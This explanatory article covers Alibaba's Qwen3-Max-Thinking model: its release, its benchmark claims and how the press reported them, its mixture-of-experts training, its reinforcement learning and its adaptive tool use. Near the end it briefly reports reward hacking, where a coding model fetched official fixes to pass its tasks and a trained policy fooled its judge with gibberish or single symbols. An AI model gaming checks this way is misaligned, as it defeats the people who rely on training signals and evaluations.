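# Qwen3-Max-Thinking: Alibaba's January 2026 reasoning model and its claim to match GPT-5.2

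## What Alibaba released on 26 January 2026 and what it claimed

On 26 January 2026 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, released Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a large language model that it said performed about as well as the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Customers could use the model over the internet but could not download it. It is no longer Alibaba's top model; the current flagship is Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

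### Qwen and the Max line

Alibaba's cloud division develops Qwen, a family of models that it first opened to test users in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen. The models vary in size, which is usually measured by the number of parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run, study or adapt it, but if the weights are closed, outsiders can use the model only through services run by the developer or its partners.

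Qwen owes much of its reputation to open weights. By January 2026, developers had built more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen models and downloaded the family over a billion times, more than Meta's Llama. Song, in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*, took those figures from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In its report on the launch, the technology news site VentureBeat noted that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said his company relied on Qwen's free models as a cheaper alternative to American ones.

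The Max models are the largest in the family. Alibaba started the line in January 2025 and for a year and a half offered it only through its chat app, Qwen Chat, and its API (application programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests to a model), while publishing the weights of many smaller models. The first Max model that anyone could download was Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. Qwen3-Max-Thinking came out before then, so outside testers have had to test the model as they found it on a hosted service.

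### How a reasoning model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units roughly the length of a short word or part of a word. It produces its answer one token at a time, and providers bill by the token. A reasoning model is further trained to write out a long chain of intermediate thinking, also made of tokens, before it answers. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported in *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) that Qwen3-Max-Thinking generated 86 million tokens on the company's standard set of tests, of which 79 million were reasoning.

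Developers teach models this habit largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a scoring system grades each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do much of the grading by checking the final answer or running the code.

Large models are expensive to run because a conventional design puts every token through all the parameters. A mixture of experts divides much of the model into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 4 percent of them on any one token. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* that Alibaba used this design for two models in its Qwen3 series of April 2025.

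A model's context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account in one request. The user's question, any attached documents and the model's own thinking must all fit inside it.

Test-time scaling is a way to improve a model's answers by using more computation while it answers, without further training. In the standard form, parallel sampling and aggregation, the model makes several independent attempts at the same problem, and a further step combines them into one answer, for instance by majority vote. More attempts use more tokens, which increases the user's bill.

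Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. The same model often scores higher when it can search the web or gets several attempts at each question. Two correct scores for one model on one benchmark can therefore differ by several points, as happened with Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

### The release

The Qwen team announced the model on X on Monday, 26 January, calling it "our most capable reasoning model yet" in a post that the news site TestingCatalog reproduced. Song put the release late that day, and Caixin Global's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026) gives the same date. The public could try the model in Qwen Chat, and developers could use it through Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for building AI applications, under the name qwen3-max-2026-01-23.

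The date in that name, 23 January, is when Alibaba took the snapshot, the frozen copy of the model from which it made this version, according to the web-hosting company Vercel's listing. Blackbox AI, which offers the model through its own service, gives 23 January as the release date. Alibaba announced the model on 26 January, and its Model Studio update log, Alibaba Cloud's *Model lifecycle and updates*, lists it under 27 January. The Korean news site DigitalToday also dated the launch to 27 January. The log has a similar gap for the first Max model, whose name carries the date 25 January 2025 but whose entry is dated two days later.

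In the same log, Alibaba lists the model as a new snapshot of Qwen3-Max, succeeding one from September 2025. The snapshot combines thinking and non-thinking modes in a single model, and developers turn thinking on with a setting in the request. "Qwen3-Max-Thinking" is in effect the marketing name for this snapshot with thinking turned on. In thinking mode, the model can also call tools such as web search and a code interpreter while reasoning, without the user having to select them.

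Qwen3-Max-Thinking works only with text. Artificial Analysis found no multimodal input or output, and Blackbox AI lists text as the only format for both. An online encyclopedia entry on Qwen wrongly says the model generates pictures and video. The model's context window is 262,144 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words. Most listings give this as "256K", counting in units of 1,024.

### The models it was up against

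Alibaba published its scores beside those of four other recent models. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Between those two releases, OpenAI released a coding model, and TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) counted three changes of leader within those seven days. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, released V3.2 on 1 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than seven weeks before Alibaba's launch.

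Alibaba claimed parity with three strong American models. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page in the research group's model database, ranks that model second of the 148 it was tracking at the time of release. Alibaba's results table also includes DeepSeek V3.2, but Alibaba did not name it in the parity claim.

OpenAI sold GPT-5.2 in three versions: Instant for everyday questions, Thinking for harder work, and Pro for problems where a better answer justifies a longer wait. Alibaba compared its model with Thinking, and its table has no column for Pro. In a news article about the launch, Alibaba Cloud specified "GPT-5.2-Thinking-xhigh", where xhigh is the highest setting for how much the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) has results for both Thinking and Pro at that setting, and Pro did better on several tests, including the one used for Alibaba's most publicised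 score.

### Three claims

The broadest claim in Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond its Limits* (2026), is that the model's results on 19 benchmarks were "comparable" to those of leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Thinking. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, following instructions, using tools and reading long documents. Alibaba did not specify how close two scores had to be to count as comparable, and it gave no overall average, so readers have to decide how many benchmarks a model can lose, and by how much, and still be comparable.

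A second claim concerns Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-written questions across many subjects. Models can take it from memory or with tools (here, web search and running code). With tools, Alibaba reported 49.8 for an ordinary run and 58.3 for what it calls heavy mode, in which the model works through a problem in several rounds. Both scores are higher than those of the four other models in the table, the best of which is Gemini 3 Pro at 45.8. Alibaba's post was fairly restrained, saying that heavy mode let the model surpass Gemini 3 Pro "on key reasoning benchmarks", while the claim of a world record appeared in the press.

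Alibaba also made a claim about heavy mode, a form of test-time scaling in which the model makes fewer parallel attempts, condenses what it has learned from them, and uses those lessons in the next round. Alibaba said that this consistently beat standard parallel sampling and aggregation "with roughly the same token consumption", and gave results on five benchmarks. This claim is independent of the claim that the model matches its American rivals, because it concerns two ways of running the same model and the main table does not depend on it.

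### How the press reported it

News reports differed on how strong the overall claim was. Song repeated Alibaba's word, "comparable", and DigitalToday described "competitive performance". Caixin Global reported the claim that the model outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro across multiple benchmarks. This also fits the table, where Alibaba's model beats each of them on some tests and trails on others, but it gives a different impression from "comparable". VentureBeat went further and wrote that the results "suggest the gap has closed".

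The reports differed more sharply on HLE. VentureBeat reported a score of 49.8 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, compared with 45.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and 45.5 for GPT-5.2-Thinking. Song reported 58.3, with the same scores for the other two models, and described the exam only as "a tool-use benchmark". *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking AI makes its debut!*, from the Taiwanese technology site mashdigi, also gave 58.3. It called the score the highest in the world and said a lead of more than ten points generally counts as "generational".

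All of these numbers come from Alibaba's post, and they differ because some are from ordinary runs and others from heavy mode. The lead over Gemini 3 Pro is 4 points in an ordinary run and 12.5 in heavy mode, so mashdigi's talk of a generation depends entirely on heavy mode. Neither Song nor mashdigi mentioned that the same model had scored 49.8 without it. Song's other headline figure, 91.5 on a test of olympiad-level mathematics, is also a heavy-mode score; the ordinary run got 83.9.

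VentureBeat used the more conservative HLE figure but made two errors elsewhere. It reported heavy mode's improvement on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, as a rise from 90.3 to 92.8, but the 90.3 already used parallel sampling. An ordinary run had scored 87.4. It also cited Arena-Hard v2, where Alibaba's model led Claude Opus 4.5 by 90.2 to 76.7, as evidence of coding skill, although Alibaba had listed that test under instruction following and alignment. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on SWE Verified, the only test in the table listed under agentic coding.

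## From Qwen3-Max-Preview to the full release: size, data and training

On 5 September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Max-Preview, the first public version of the model that became Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It had more than one trillion parameters, making it the largest Qwen model at the time, but it had no reasoning mode. Binyuan Hui of the Qwen team confirmed that reasoning was "on the way", VentureBeat reported. In Alibaba's internal tests the preview beat the company's previous best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Max-Preview, its largest language model yet*.

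The official version, Qwen3-Max, followed on 24 September. It too was an "Instruct" model, which answers directly without a long chain of thought. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3-Max*, also announced a reasoning variant, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which was still in training and not available to the public.

Artificial Analysis dates the release of a preview of the reasoning variant to 3 November. ToolNavs' *Qwen releases early preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking* describes it as an intermediate checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Developers turned on its thinking with the same setting as in the January version. Alibaba continued training until the January snapshot, which scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, compared with 32 for the preview.

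The name Qwen3-Max-Thinking therefore covers at least three stages of one model: the unfinished version that Alibaba tested in September, the November checkpoint and the January release. A score for one stage does not apply to the others, which matters most for the best-known result from the autumn.

### The perfect mathematics scores

In September Alibaba reported that Qwen3-Max-Thinking had scored 100 percent on two mathematics contests, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME 25) and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). AIME is for strong secondary-school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

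The model used a code interpreter and what Alibaba Cloud called "parallel test-time compute techniques", which The Decoder described as parallel sampling. Both suit these contests, because a short program can find some whole-number answers by checking every possibility, and taking the most common answer from several attempts can correct an occasional mistake. The post listed the result under "Qwen3-Max-Thinking (Heavy)", so the score belongs with January's heavy-mode results, not the ordinary runs.

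Alibaba's September chart compared these scores with those of GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. GPT-5 Pro was OpenAI's most expensive setting at the time, so Alibaba was comparing its own heavy configuration with a rival's. Alibaba dropped the Pro version from its January table.

Digital Watch's *Qwen3-Max-Thinking hits perfect scores as Alibaba raises the bar on AI reasoning* reported the two scores of 100 percent and a match with OpenAI's top model, but did not mention the code interpreter or the parallel attempts. Someone who read the article after January could easily think the scores were the finished model's.

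Alibaba did not repeat the claim at the full release. Its January table has no row for AIME and lists the finished model at 98.0 on the February 2025 HMMT, behind GPT-5.2-Thinking at 99.4. Alibaba presented the 98.0 as an ordinary result, without the aids used in September, so the drop from 100 does not mean the model got worse.

Opper, a company that resells access to many models, lists a much lower AIME 2025 score for the November checkpoint. Its page *Qwen3 Max Thinking (Preview)* gives 82 percent, among scores it describes as independent, but does not give the test conditions or the original source. The 18-point gap from the perfect score could come from the missing code interpreter, from single attempts instead of several, or from differences between the two checkpoints. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a user would have got the perfect score from one ordinary request.

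### A bigger model on the same amount of text

Alibaba said that Qwen3-Max has more than one trillion parameters and was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. Song reported the company's figure for the January model as "more than 36 trillion", which is consistent with Alibaba having kept the September base model and trained it further.

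The best comparison is Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest of the open models that Alibaba published in April 2025. It has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) states that it was also trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-Max therefore had more than four times as many parameters but roughly the same amount of training data, and the number of training tokens per parameter fell from about 153 to 36 or less. The title of Alibaba's September post, "Qwen3-Max: Just Scale it", fits the increase in model size but not the amount of training data.

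The Qwen Team described the smaller model's training data. Alibaba used one of its vision models to extract text from large numbers of PDF documents, and other Qwen models to generate textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code. Training began with over 30 trillion tokens of general text in 119 languages, followed by about 5 trillion tokens richer in science, mathematics and programming. The final stage used hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents, in sequences of up to 32,768 tokens.

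Alibaba has not confirmed that it trained Qwen3-Max on the same 36 trillion tokens. The training recipe cannot have been identical, because Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on sequences of up to a million tokens. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the model's specific training data and methods as undisclosed.

That report also noted that the September model, still without reasoning, scored just behind the smaller Qwen3-235B-A22B on Artificial Analysis's index, although it had scored higher in Alibaba's own tests. Since four times the parameters had not produced a clear lead on outside tests, the case for parity with American models had to rest on whatever Alibaba did after pretraining.

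### How the model chooses its experts

Qwen3-Max is a mixture of experts, and Alibaba describes its architecture as following the design of the Qwen3 series. In that design, the text passes through a stack of layers, many of which have their own set of sub-networks, or experts. A further small network, the router, gives every expert a score for the token at hand. The highest-scoring few process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores:

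y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where x is the token's internal representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its score.

Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers with 128 experts each, and 8 experts in each layer process each token. That is about 6 percent of the experts, but about 9 percent of the parameters are active because some other parts of the model, such as attention, which relates tokens to one another, process every token. Alibaba has not published these counts for Qwen3-Max.

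Left to itself, a router tends to develop favourites. Experts that it picks early get more training, improve faster and attract still more tokens, while the others sit idle and waste their parameters. There is a practical cost too: engineers spread the experts across many chips, and one overloaded chip holds up the rest. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use, the load-balancing loss:

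L = N × Σ fᵢpᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average score the router gives that expert. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. If tokens and scores are split equally, every fᵢ and pᵢ is 1/4 and L is 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with a score of 1, L is 4. Training cannot change fᵢ directly, because it is a count of choices already made, but it can change the scores behind pᵢ. The more tokens an expert has received, the harder the penalty pushes its scores down.

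The penalty's effect depends on which tokens are counted. In training, each group of chips processes a small batch of text, and many small batches make up the global batch used for one learning step. In *Demons in the Detail*, a paper largely from the Qwen team, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that common training software computed the penalty within each small batch and then averaged the results. A small batch holds only a handful of texts, often from a single field, so the router had to spread even a page of program code evenly over all the experts.

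If a router has two experts and two small batches, one all code and the other all poetry, it might send the code to expert A and the poetry to expert B. Within each batch, one expert handles every token, so L is 2, the worst possible value. Over both batches together, each expert handles half the tokens, so L is 1, the best possible value. The small-batch penalty therefore discourages this specialisation, while the global penalty does not.

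The paper's remedy adds little overhead because the chips share only their counts, one number per expert. Each chip then computes its penalty with the global fᵢ. If there are too few chips to cover the global batch at once, a buffer accumulates the counts over successive steps.

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes both ways. For a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens of text, balancing over a much larger batch raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 48.07 to 54.28. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, rose less, from 59.99 to 60.78, and the score on a Chinese-language test hardly changed. The experts also became more specialised. Under small-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15 percent of the tokens from the code or mathematics samples, while under global balancing many experts each received more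 than 20 percent of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text used the same experts most, and these hardly overlapped with the experts used most for code.

The global count covers more tokens as well as more varied ones, so the improvement might have come from the number of tokens rather than their variety. To test this, the researchers balanced on a random sample of the global batch that was only as large as a small batch. This worked almost as well as full global balancing, which suggests that variety was the cause. Global balancing made each training step take 5.8 percent longer in a 43-billion-parameter model, but adding back a very weak small-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent.

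Alibaba used global balancing in the earlier Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models as well as in Qwen3-Max, so the method does not explain why the larger model should be better than the smaller ones. The paper's experiments make it likely that the method helped, but the largest model tested was less than a twentieth of the size of Qwen3-Max, and nobody has published a test at a trillion parameters.

### Claims about the training run

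Alibaba Cloud reported that the pretraining of Qwen3-Max ran without any loss spikes. The loss is the model's prediction error, and it should fall smoothly. In large runs it sometimes jumps, and engineers then go back to an earlier saved copy or change the data, which takes extra time and computation. Alibaba said it needed to do neither, and it credited the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts design. Outsiders have no training logs to check this against. A smooth run would have saved money, but it doesn't show how well the finished model reasons.

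The company also claimed a 30 percent relative gain in training efficiency over Qwen2.5-Max, measured by model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity that goes into useful work on the model. Alibaba did not give the utilisation for either model, but a rise from 30 to 39 percent, for example, would be a gain of this size. On the same chips, the same amount of arithmetic would take about 23 percent less time. The gain came from a better way of dividing the work among chips. The time lost to hardware failures also fell to a fifth of what it had been for Qwen2.5-Max.

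Alibaba used a method called ChunkFlow for long texts. In *Efficient Long Context Fine-tuning with Chunk Flow*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe that long texts are rare even in data meant for long-context training. In one public collection of conversations, over 90 percent of the texts were shorter than 1,000 tokens, while the longest had 303,000. If engineers reserve enough memory and chips for the longest text, most of that capacity is idle most of the time. In one of the paper's examples, using 16 chips instead of 4 to accommodate the rare long texts cut training speed on the ordinary ones by about 65 percent.

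ChunkFlow packs short texts together and splits long ones, so that every chunk is about the same size. Each token in a long text depends on the tokens before it, so the system processes the pieces in order and keeps a compact record of earlier pieces to use when processing later ones. It discards the bulkier intermediate results and recomputes them when it needs them for learning. This repeats some of the calculation, but peak memory depends on chunk size rather than text length.

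In tests on the older Qwen2.5 models, Yuan and colleagues measured training speeds up to 4.53 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a widely used training system. For Qwen3-Max, Alibaba reported three times the throughput of context parallelism, the usual way of splitting one long text among several chips. The two figures use different baselines, and only the first comes from a published experiment. The method let Alibaba train Qwen3-Max on texts of a million tokens, but the model it sells has a context window only about a quarter as long.

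### A rough estimate of the computation

Researchers often estimate the arithmetic in a pretraining run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four more. Only the active parameters count, because the rest aren't used for that token.

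Alibaba has not disclosed how many of Qwen3-Max's parameters are active. If 50 billion were active, a figure chosen only for illustration, the formula would give 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over twice the computation for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

Other trillion-parameter designs show how far off this figure might be. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with one trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. Alibaba's later model, which NVIDIA calls Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B in a technical post, has 95 billion active parameters, about 4 percent of its total. Qwen3-235B-A22B has a higher share, about 9 percent. The table applies each of these shares to a model with exactly one trillion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens.

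| Assumption | Active parameters | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|
| Same number active as in MAI-Thinking-1 | 35 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Same share active as in Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 40 billion | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Illustrative figure | 50 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Same share active as in Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| For comparison: Qwen3-235B-A22B itself | 22 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

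The estimates for Qwen3-Max differ by a factor of almost three, and all of them could be somewhat low because Alibaba says the model has "over" one trillion parameters. They also leave out failed experiments, the extra attention computation for very long texts and, more importantly for a reasoning model, all of the reinforcement learning.

### What heavy reinforcement learning could mean

The January launch post attributes the model's gains to larger size and "substantial computational resources for reinforcement learning". Alibaba Cloud's news article instead describes scaling up the parameters "for reinforcement learning", as if the two were one step. Neither gives a figure for the reinforcement learning. The closest explanation is in the May 2025 report on the smaller Qwen3 models, where the Qwen Team described four stages of post-training, the process that turns a text predictor into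 a usable assistant.

In the first stage, the model learned to reason at length by training on examples. The team collected mathematics, programming, logic and science problems with answers that a computer could check, and discarded problems that an older model could solve without reasoning. Another Qwen model wrote candidate solutions, and the team removed any that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. The team kept this stage short to leave room for improvement in the next.

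The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems, each with an automatic checker. The team used a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, set out the calculation. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The method then compares the attempt with its group:

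Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, with no information about which steps were good or bad. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. This helps explain why the team wanted problems that were as hard as possible but still within the model's reach.

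This stage used fewer than 4,000 problems, a tiny data set by the standards of pretraining. In 170 training steps, it raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the 2024 AIME from 70.1 to 85.1.

Stage three combined thinking and non-thinking modes in one model. The team fine-tuned it on some examples with a chain of thought and others with an empty space in its place, along with markers that let the user choose the mode. The model could also answer from unfinished reasoning when the software stopped its thinking at a limit set by the user and told it to answer, though it had not been specifically trained to do this. The January version of Qwen3-Max also combines both modes, so Alibaba must have done some form of this step, but it has not described how.

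The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, keeping to a format and using tools. Fixed rules scored some answers. For others, a language model compared the answer with a reference, or a separate model trained on human preferences gave a score. Alibaba's brief account of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's tool-use training mentions similar rule-based and model-based feedback.

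The later stages improved some skills and weakened others in Qwen3-32B, a smaller model in the series that the Qwen Team tested after each stage. Between the second stage and the fourth, its score on an in-house test of tool use rose from 63.3 to 85.5, and on a test of following instructions from 73.0 to 85.0. But its AIME 2024 score in thinking mode fell from 83.8 to 81.4, and its score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 68.4 to 65.7. The team suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened the model on the hardest ones, and accepted the decline for the sake of versatility. Alibaba published no scores by stage for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so it is unknown whether that model declined in a similar way.

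The "substantial" computation could have gone into more problems, more attempts at each, longer chains of thought, or many more than 170 steps. It could also have gone into tasks in which the model acts in a software environment and learns from the results. The May 2025 report slightly supports this last possibility, because in its conclusion the team planned to use more computation for reinforcement learning, "with a particular emphasis on agent-based RL systems". But that plan was for the team's future work in general and doesn't describe this model.

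The same report gives some reasons for caution about the benefits of more reinforcement learning. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of chip time and raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6. But when the model had 64 tries at each problem, the share it solved at least once stayed at 90.0 percent. Training had made it more reliable on problems it could already solve, without adding new ones. Learning from a stronger model's outputs led to higher scores on both measures with about a tenth of the chip time, but a company training its largest model may not have a stronger one to learn from. Adhinarta and colleagues found more modest gains on programming problems that were not in the training data. After 200 steps of GRPO, two small Qwen3 models solved 3.7 and 4.9 percentage points more of these problems. None of these experiments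 used a model close to a trillion parameters.

### What Alibaba has left out

Alibaba has not disclosed how much computation it used for reinforcement learning on Qwen3-Max-Thinking, what problems it used, or its training recipe. It also has not said whether the model went through the same four training stages as the earlier models.

A technical report might have filled these gaps, but none appears to have come out by December 2026. The September post refers readers to the Qwen3 report and to the papers on load balancing and ChunkFlow, all of which predate Qwen3-Max. Each launch post provides a citation to itself for anyone who wants to cite the model. Researchers have also had to cite web pages for some later models. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026) cites the May 2025 report for Qwen3 but company web pages for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6.

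The lack of information about training data matters more for the claim of parity than the missing parameter counts. The 2025 AIME and the February 2025 HMMT took place months before Alibaba reported its perfect scores, and their problems and solutions were soon widely available online. When the Qwen Team built the first-stage examples for the smaller models, it removed solutions that looked too similar to its own validation problems. Alibaba has not described any such filtering for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score on a public test comes from reasoning and how much comes from having trained on the problems.

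## How the model chooses between search, memory and code

Qwen3-Max-Thinking decides for itself when to search the web, recall stored details about the user or run code while it works on an answer. Alibaba calls this adaptive tool use. In its launch post, Alibaba Cloud contrasted it with earlier approaches, in which users had to pick a tool before each task. A user who forgot to turn on search got an answer based only on the model's training.

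### From question to answer

A language model can only produce text, so its tool calls are text too. The model reasons about the question and, if it needs a tool, writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its input, such as a search query or a line of code. The surrounding software recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then reasons again and either makes another call or writes its answer.

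Alibaba Cloud's developer page *Code interpreter* illustrates the loop with a request to calculate 123 to the power of 23 and divide the result by 5. The model planned the two steps and sent the code `123**23` to the interpreter. It copied the 49-digit answer into a second line of code that divided it by 5, then reported both results.

Each pass through the loop uses more tokens because the model has to reread the conversation along with the new result. In another of the page's examples, a question about 123 to the power of 21 had used 287 input tokens before the model ran a one-line calculation in code and 734 afterwards.

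Alibaba has not published a rule for when the model should call a tool. Vercel, a web-hosting company, says in its listing for the model, *Qwen 3 Max Thinking*, that low confidence in a fact automatically triggers a search. Alibaba mentions no such trigger in its launch posts and attributes the behaviour to training, so the choice may depend on many learned cues rather than an explicit measure of confidence.

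### What each tool adds and how it can fail

Search supplies information that is newer than the training data or too obscure for the model to have learned reliably. The answer then depends on the pages the search returns, which may be outdated, wrong or about something else. The model can also misreport a good source.

The code interpreter runs Python, which suits exact calculation, data analysis and charts. It runs whatever code the model writes, so a wrong formula gives a wrong answer. It can also lose precision. The division by 5 returned 2.338016430028866e+47 because ordinary division in Python keeps only about 16 significant digits. The exact result has 48 digits before the decimal point, but the model's answer gave the rounded figure with no note that it was rounded.

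The model can also make a mistake in a step where it doesn't use the tool. In one sample answer, it miscounted the digits in 123 to the power of 21 as 43 instead of 44. A second line of code could have counted them. The sample carries the January model's name, but its timestamp is 31 October 2025, so an earlier version probably produced it.

Alibaba did not explain in January how the memory tool works. It had introduced a feature called Chat Memory the previous October. Pandaily's *Qwen Launches Chat Memory* (2025) describes the feature as storing details that the user asks the assistant to remember and recalling them in later conversations. This saves the user from repeating them, but a stored detail can go out of date, for instance when the user moves to another city, or appear in an answer where it isn't relevant.

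### Qwen Chat and the API

The tools are ready to use in Qwen Chat, but in the API a developer has to turn on each one, and the model chooses only among the tools that are on. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Web search*, once search is on, the model judges whether a question needs it and otherwise answers from its own knowledge.

Alibaba Cloud's *Web extractor* documents another API tool, which reads the full content of particular web pages. The API has no equivalent of the memory tool. Alibaba Cloud's *OpenAI compatible*, a guide to one of the API's request formats, lists the built-in tools as web search, web extraction, the code interpreter and two kinds of image search. A developer can link a request to an earlier response, but this carries over one conversation and doesn't store lasting facts about a user.

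| Tool | Qwen Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Built in | Works with or without thinking mode |
| Web extractor | Not among the tools Alibaba announced | Needs thinking mode and web search |
| Code interpreter | Built in | Needs thinking mode |
| Memory | Built in | Not among the built-in tools |

Developers cannot combine the code interpreter with function calling, which lets a model use a developer's own tools, such as a company database. Chat Completions, a widely used request format that OpenAI designed, returns neither the code that the model ran nor its search sources. Developers who want to check the model's work can get both through DashScope, Alibaba's own format.

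These differences also affect independent tests. An API request without tools tests the model's own knowledge and reasoning, but the same question typed into Qwen Chat may also test a search engine.

### Training the model to use tools

Alibaba described the training only briefly. It first fine-tuned the model to use tools, which usually means training it on examples of well-made tool calls. The model then trained further on diverse tasks with rule-based and model-based feedback. This second stage resembles the last round of reinforcement learning that the Qwen Team used for the earlier Qwen3 models.

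Rule-based feedback comes from a fixed program, such as one that compares a maths answer with the known one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99 percent of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but on average the checkers rejected about 14 percent of correct answers. A checker may not recognise, for instance, that 3 hours and 180 minutes are the same.

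A model can also learn to pass the check without doing the task. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in Alibaba's training of a coding model. The tasks came from real software projects on GitHub, a site where developers store code. A copy of a project can accidentally include its later history, including the official fix, which the model can look up with a single command. Many new ways of cheating appeared later in training. The engineers blocked any tool call that combined a link to a project with a network command such as git, curl or wget, and manual checks then found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

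Model-based feedback comes from another language model acting as a judge. It suits tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a market report, and the judge can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, adding a small judge to the rule-based checker raised the average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3.

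They then tried a judge they had trained specifically to check answers. After about 450 training steps, rewards surged while the answers got worse. The model had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or a long run of gibberish, which the judge marked as correct. Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter judge specialised in mathematics still accepted 37.8 percent of the wrong answers in one type of attack.

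### Two hands-on trials

The best published example of the model choosing its own tools is a test by the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), described in *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026). QbitAI told the model that memory-chip prices were soaring and asked it to work out which shares this had affected and chart their prices, without mentioning any tools. The model's reasoning, shown in a sidebar, indicated that it first gathered material from the web, then ran code to analyse the data and draw the charts. In less than a minute it produced a report on the causes of the price rise, the industries that gained and lost, and the outlook for memory chips. QbitAI did not report checking the share prices or the analysis.

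QbitAI also asked the model to find a classical Chinese essay online and use code to replace one of its most common characters with the word for "meow". This was a weaker test of how the model chooses tools, because the request appears to have named both.

Silicon Star, another Chinese technology publication, had more mixed results. The model failed often at first. It later produced good e-commerce pages, but its hand-controlled game had poor aim. QbitAI got a similar game to work, in which the player pops balloons by pinching finger and thumb in front of a webcam. QbitAI's prompt was very detailed and asked for a calibration step and smoothing to steady the pointer, which may explain some of the difference. Both games tested the model's programming more than its choice of tools.

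The memory-chip report shows that the model can combine search and code unprompted, but one success is little evidence of reliability. A model that completed only half of such tasks would still pass a single trial half the time, but it would pass ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Neither publication ran its tasks enough times to estimate a success rate or gave the same tasks to GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, so the trials cannot support or refute the claim of parity.

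### Does search reduce hallucination?

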